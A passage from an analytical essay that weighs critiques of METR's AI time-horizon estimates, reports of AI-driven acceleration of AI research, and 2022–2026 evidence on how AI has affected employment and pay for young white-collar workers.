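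METR also paid the testers $50 to $100 an hour, which Witkin and Levitz think encouraged them to work slowly. Levitz leaves out the bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. On a task that took people four hours on average, a tester paid $100 an hour earned another $200 for succeeding and $400 more for being the fastest. Witkin argues that most testers were too unlikely to win the speed bonus for it to matter, but the incentive to work slowly was still weaker than Levitz suggests.

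The last objection is that models may have memorized some answers. Levitz writes that about a third of the tasks had public solutions, but Witkin's estimate of a third applies only to one group, which supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in the 2025 study. METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks (METR, 2026), and the 14.5-hour figure comes from the larger set.

METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it appeared, but it has addressed most of these points elsewhere. It agrees that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, and compares its testers to new hires or freelance contractors, who also lack background knowledge. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that different ways of counting human time could change the horizons by more than a quarter, and argued that consistency mattered most. METR also warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all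 jobs, since most jobs involve other people and results that no computer can score.

The main defense of METR's estimates is that the trend matters more than the level. Even if every horizon is ten times too long, each doubling still takes the same number of months. Witkin answers that the error may not be the same for every task. Suppose METR measures growth from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings, but an expert would do the 16-hour tasks in 4 hours and the 1-hour tasks in 1. Then the real horizon has doubled only twice, and progress has been half as fast as it looked.

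William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models find 30-minute tasks hardly any harder than 2-minute ones, so part of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in the models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so this doesn't explain the recent growth. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's calculations with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and an error as large as the typical difference between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which could change the doubling time. For now, Witkin's objections are good reasons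 to distrust any particular number of hours, but they do little to undermine the exponential trend.

### METR's results of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI models were quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure. METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Time horizons on the earlier plot had doubled every four months, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

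Horizons measured on the new set of tasks are not directly comparable with Levitz's 14.5 hours, which came from the old set. If a model had a 14.5-hour horizon in February and horizons doubled every four months, its successors would reach about 69 hours by November. But suppose the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, and the successors' measured horizon on them is only 35 hours. Plotting both results on one chart would then show a slowdown that had not happened.

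Levitz's doubt that AI has been improving exponentially has not held up for software tasks that a computer can check. His doubt is better supported for ordinary office work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work. METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

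In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI measured on its employees' real work and 41 times what Google measured. Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. But the data came from research and engineering work at AI companies, where one would expect AI to do better than in an insurance office, which has messier records and fewer people who know how to use the tools.

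There is now some evidence for self-improvement, which Levitz treated as a hypothesis in March. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

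A doubling of speed is not yet the runaway process in the forecasts. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages: better AI does more research labor, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI. He thinks the evidence for the first stage is now much stronger. But researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow the loop later. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but still thinks an "intelligence explosion" is far from inevitable. None of this refutes Levitz's more cautious point that a technology can improve exponentially for a while and then stall. But that point is less reassuring than his original one, because it depends on a slowdown that has not yet appeared in METR's data.

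### What Levitz concedes

Levitz ends by conceding that office workers could do badly even if all four of his reasons are sound, because AI might replace a large minority of them and push down pay for the rest.

He also doubts that customers want much more of some services. A company buys a compliance audit because the law or an insurer requires one, and it won't buy more audits if the price falls. The same is true of most tax returns. In this kind of work, a tool that makes each employee more productive will tend to eliminate jobs, even if every remaining employee is indispensable.

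His last concession weakens the argument about pace, since AI doesn't have to improve exponentially to do harm. Suppose an AI draft is worth 70 percent as much as a translator's finished page, and gains three percentage points a year. Even at that slow, linear pace, the translator's revisions, which account for the other 30 percent, would lose half their value in five years and all of it in ten.

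## What the employment and wage data show

Levitz's first reason for doubting an AI jobs crisis is that it "keeps not happening". When he wrote in March 2026, AI had been able to write code and review legal documents at a near-human level for over a year, yet he put American unemployment near 4 percent. His figure is slightly low, since the rate was 4.5 percent in November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But even that rate was less than a quarter of the 20 percent in the forecast he was answering.

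A low national unemployment rate rules out mass layoffs, but smaller losses could barely change it. The American labor force is about 170 million people. If AI had eliminated 300,000 office jobs and half of those workers had found other work, the remaining 150,000 would raise the unemployment rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Levitz therefore also looks at the occupations most at risk. Customer service employment fell 10 percent from 2023 to 2024, then held steady, and job postings for software developers rose in the year before his essay.

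### What employers say and do

Levitz cites a KPMG survey from December 2025 in which 92 percent of chief executives planned to increase their head counts, while 69 percent were devoting a large share of their budgets to AI. In an EY-Parthenon survey a month later, 69 percent expected AI to lead them to keep or expand their payrolls. These answers suggest that few executives were planning large cuts, or at least that few would admit to it. They don't show which jobs are safe, because a bank that hires 200 salespeople and drops 100 junior analysts has still increased its head count. Up to 31 percent of executives in the second survey also did not expect to keep all their staff. If each of their companies cut a tenth of its workers, the other companies made no change, and all the companies were the same size, about 3 percent of jobs would disappear.

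Levitz admits that the executives could be bluffing, so he turns to what firms have done. In a study of 12,000 European businesses, those that adopted AI became 4 percent more productive and did not reduce their staff. (This is probably a 2026 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues.) As with the translators, a firm can keep everyone after such a gain only if it sells about 4 percent more. Some of those sales may come from rivals that don't use AI, and a study of adopters would miss any jobs lost at those rivals. The firms that adopted AI may also have been growing already. The study is good evidence that adopting AI doesn't lead straight to layoffs, but firms might not keep all their staff if productivity rose by 40 percent.

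Levitz's least reassuring figure is that employment in America's core white-collar industries (finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services) fell by 1.9 percent between November 2022 and January 2026. As he points out, these industries normally add jobs outside recessions, so the shortfall is larger than 1.9 percent. If employment would otherwise have grown by 1 percent a year, it ended up about 5 percent lower than expected. However, industry totals combine different occupations, such as a bank's analysts and its security guards, so they don't show which jobs were lost or why.

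### The Stanford payroll study

The best evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. Levitz gives it one sentence and no numbers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to September 2025, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25. The government's monthly household survey reaches only about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to track young programmers reliably.

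The economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. From late 2022 to September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by 6 percent, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same groups grew by more than 8 percent.

Young programmers might simply work for companies that were doing badly. To deal with this, the economists fitted the following model separately for each age group:

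log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

Here y is the number of workers that firm f employs in exposure group q in month t. α captures the firm's usual mix of jobs, and β captures anything that affects the whole firm in a given month, such as a lost contract or a more expensive loan. γ measures how employment in an exposed group has changed since October 2022 relative to the least exposed group in the same firms. For example, if the number of young workers at a firm falls by 5 percent in the least exposed jobs and 20 percent in the most exposed, the relative decline is 16 percent, because 0.80 divided by 0.95 is 0.84.

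Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a relative decline of 16 percent for the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs, and much smaller, statistically insignificant changes for older workers. Their estimate is 15 log points, which strictly means that employment in the exposed jobs was 14 percent below the benchmark, or that the benchmark was 16 percent above it. Some of the gap comes from growth in less exposed work, and a firm can shrink its young staff by hiring fewer graduates without firing anyone, so the estimate doesn't mean that one in six young office workers lost a job.

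### Were interest rates to blame?

Levitz attributes both the white-collar decline and young workers' troubles mostly to the Federal Reserve. He relies on two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), who argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the timing doesn't fit AI. Google sells AI and has an interest in the answer, but the timing is a serious objection to blaming ChatGPT for all the job-market problems since 2022.

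| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The Federal Reserve starts raising interest rates |
| March–April 2022 | Job postings peak in the most exposed occupations |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI lets developers build ChatGPT's model into their own software |
| June 2023 | Almost half the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers has already happened |
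| July 2023 | The Federal Reserve raises rates for the last time in the cycle |
| August 2023 | OpenAI releases a version of ChatGPT for large companies |
| September 2024 | The Federal Reserve makes its first cut |

For AI to have stopped hiring in 2022, companies would have had to redesign their work around an unreliable chatbot within about six months. Even in late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. Employees often use AI without a company plan, so this figure probably understates its use, but their experiments seem unlikely to have stopped hiring.

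Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring freeze would look as if it targeted young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or leaves for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older age groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

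Levitz gets some of the Fed's dates wrong. He writes that it paused its rate increases in 2024, when job postings stopped falling, and began cutting in 2025, when they started to recover. The last increase came in July 2023 and the first cut in September 2024, although the Fed resumed cutting in September 2025 after a break. His explanation therefore needs longer lags than he suggests. Postings started falling little more than a month after the first increase but didn't stop until at least five months after the last one. Monetary policy often works with a delay, but an explanation that lets the delay vary this much is hard to test.

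Other data fit neither explanation well. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found from unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022. They also found that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. Job postings in more and less exposed occupations began to diverge before 2022, with no clear further break after ChatGPT, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. That is too early for either ChatGPT or the rate increases to have started the divergence.

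The firm-level controls in the Stanford paper only partly rule out interest rates as an explanation. They account for a company that freezes all hiring because credit is expensive, but not for one that cancels next year's software project and keeps hiring drivers. That difference in hiring could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

The Stanford economists addressed this with estimates by Zens and colleagues of how much interest rates affect employment in each occupation. They found that AI-exposed occupations are less sensitive to rates on average, partly because construction is very sensitive and hardly exposed to AI. The Google economists cite the same research to support the opposite conclusion, because it found that rate increases hurt workers whose tasks are easily automated. Both can be right if the tasks that older machines could automate differ from those that generative AI can do. But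 the estimates use data from before 2020 and don't separate young workers from old ones, so they can't settle the disagreement.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied to the debate in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, conceding that other factors probably explain at least part of the early decline. With the firm-level controls, the gap becomes notable only in 2024. By then companies had had a year or more to adopt the tools, which makes the argument from the Google timeline much weaker. The reply appeared 24 days before Levitz's essay, which doesn't mention it.

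The interest-rate explanation has since become weaker. An updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended the data to June 2026, long after rates had peaked. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. The gap between the most and least exposed groups was 17.9 percentage points, and 17.8 after controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Workers aged 18 to 21, and young workers in jobs that don't require a degree, show a similar pattern, which is hard to explain by the aging of graduates alone.

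But the update also weakens the case against AI. Controlling for the share of graduates in an occupation halves the gap to about 9 points. This could mean that the pandemic harmed graduates' education, or that AI is best at what universities teach. The firm-level estimates, which produced the 16 percent figure, were sensitive to how the economists processed the data, so the economists no longer lead with those estimates. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points and not statistically significant, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources' estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points.

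Levitz's claim that interest rates explain most of the damage is therefore plausible for 2022 and 2023 but doubtful for the period since. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they cannot yet tell definitively whether AI caused the gap, which is a fair reading of their data.

### What happened to pay

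The Stanford economists found little difference in base salaries by age or exposure to AI. They suggest that employers may be slow to change pay and so first change whom they hire. But base salary leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found nearly the opposite. They compared occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th, using a government survey of wages by occupation and data from Revelio, a company that collects online career profiles and job advertisements. By 2025, median hourly wages in the government survey had fallen 4.9 percent in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment. By 2026, advertised pay had fallen 8.7 percent and starting pay 10.8 percent on the same comparison.

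| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Azar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Full-time staff of ADP's client firms, all industries | Workers in knowledge-intensive industries |
| Measure of pay | Base salary from payroll records | Median wages, advertised pay and estimated starting pay |
| Employment in exposed jobs | Lower for ages 22 to 25 | No detectable change overall |
| Pay in exposed jobs | Little difference | Lower, especially in junior positions |

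The employment results are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a large fall among them barely changes the total. The pay results are harder to reconcile. In the updated Stanford data, starting pay for young new hires isn't clearly related to AI exposure. Revelio estimates many starting salaries from job titles and other information, and those estimates could be misleading, but advertised pay fell too. ADP's clients tend to be large firms, but Azar and colleagues found the biggest pay declines in large firms, so firm size doesn't explain the disagreement either.

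Their study deals with interest rates more thoroughly in one respect. Its strictest comparisons control for anything that happened that year to a detailed occupation nationally, in a local labor market or within a firm. The pay gap remains even after these comparisons remove the effect of, for example, a national slump in hiring programmers. The size of the gap is less certain. Without the weights that make exposed and unexposed occupations more comparable, the average decline in the government data shrinks from 4.6 percent to about 1.3 percent.

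The two studies have different implications for bargaining power. If the Stanford results are right, experienced workers have kept their position while graduates struggle to get hired. Azar and colleagues describe weaker bargaining power among people with jobs too. Moves directly from one employer to another fell by 2.8 percentage points in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed, more than a quarter of their earlier level. Moves into lasting joblessness did not change significantly. Fewer outside offers can hold pay down even if nobody loses a job. Pay in junior positions also fell for workers over 40, which a study of people aged 22 to 25 can't detect.

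To measure employers' power more directly, they estimate the elasticity of separation, which is the percentage by which departures fall when a firm pays 1 percent more. A standard formula converts it into a markdown, the gap between what a worker adds to output and her wage, as a share of the wage:

markdown = 1 / (2 × elasticity of separation)

For the most exposed fifth of workers, the elasticity fell from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 2.9 afterwards, which raises the markdown from 9.7 to 17 percent. A worker who still adds $40 an hour would see her wage fall from about $36.50 to $34.20. But the same formula gives a slightly larger loss for the least exposed fifth, whose wage would fall from about $31.60 to $29. The calculation, which the economists call illustrative, is therefore better evidence that workers in general lost leverage than that AI caused the loss.

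Fear of AI could also hold down pay before AI replaces anyone. Novak (2026), in *The New York Times Doesn't Understand AI's Role in Suppressing Wages*, cites a Boston Fed study in which workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were less likely to think they could negotiate a raise. The fear may have weakened their confidence, or people with little leverage may worry more about AI. Novak also notes that hourly pay rose 3.1 percent in the year to October 2026, while the latest inflation figure was 3.7 percent. The pay figure is an average across all private-sector jobs, including many that AI barely affects, so it is weak evidence about AI's effect on pay.

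### The record to December 2026

Levitz's central claim, that AI has not caused large-scale job loss, has held so far. In July 2026, Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, despite warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

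This kind of comparison detects layoffs better than it detects failures to find a first job in a field. A programmer who loses her job counts as an unemployed programmer. A graduate who never found programming work has no previous occupation to be counted under, and if she takes a job in a café, she isn't unemployed. McCrory agrees that hiring of young people has softened in highly exposed jobs. The updated Stanford paper likewise finds that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and that young workers' departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

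National unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026 because the labor force shrank by about a million people. The number of people in work also fell, by 123,000. Some of the drop in the labor force may be a statistical effect of the population revisions the government usually makes in January, because participation has changed little since then.

Among graduates aged 25 and over, unemployment fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse of professional work. Those figures exclude most of the age group in the Stanford study. Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 rose from 5.5 percent in spring 2023 to 8.2 percent in December 2025, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

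Hiring has also slowed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, and financial firms employed 129,000 fewer people than at their peak in May 2025. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the stall to high interest rates and inflation, so the Fed may again be part of the explanation. Even after the November figures, economists expected the Fed to raise rates, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). If it does, young office workers could face another hiring freeze, and it would be even harder to tell how much of it AI caused.
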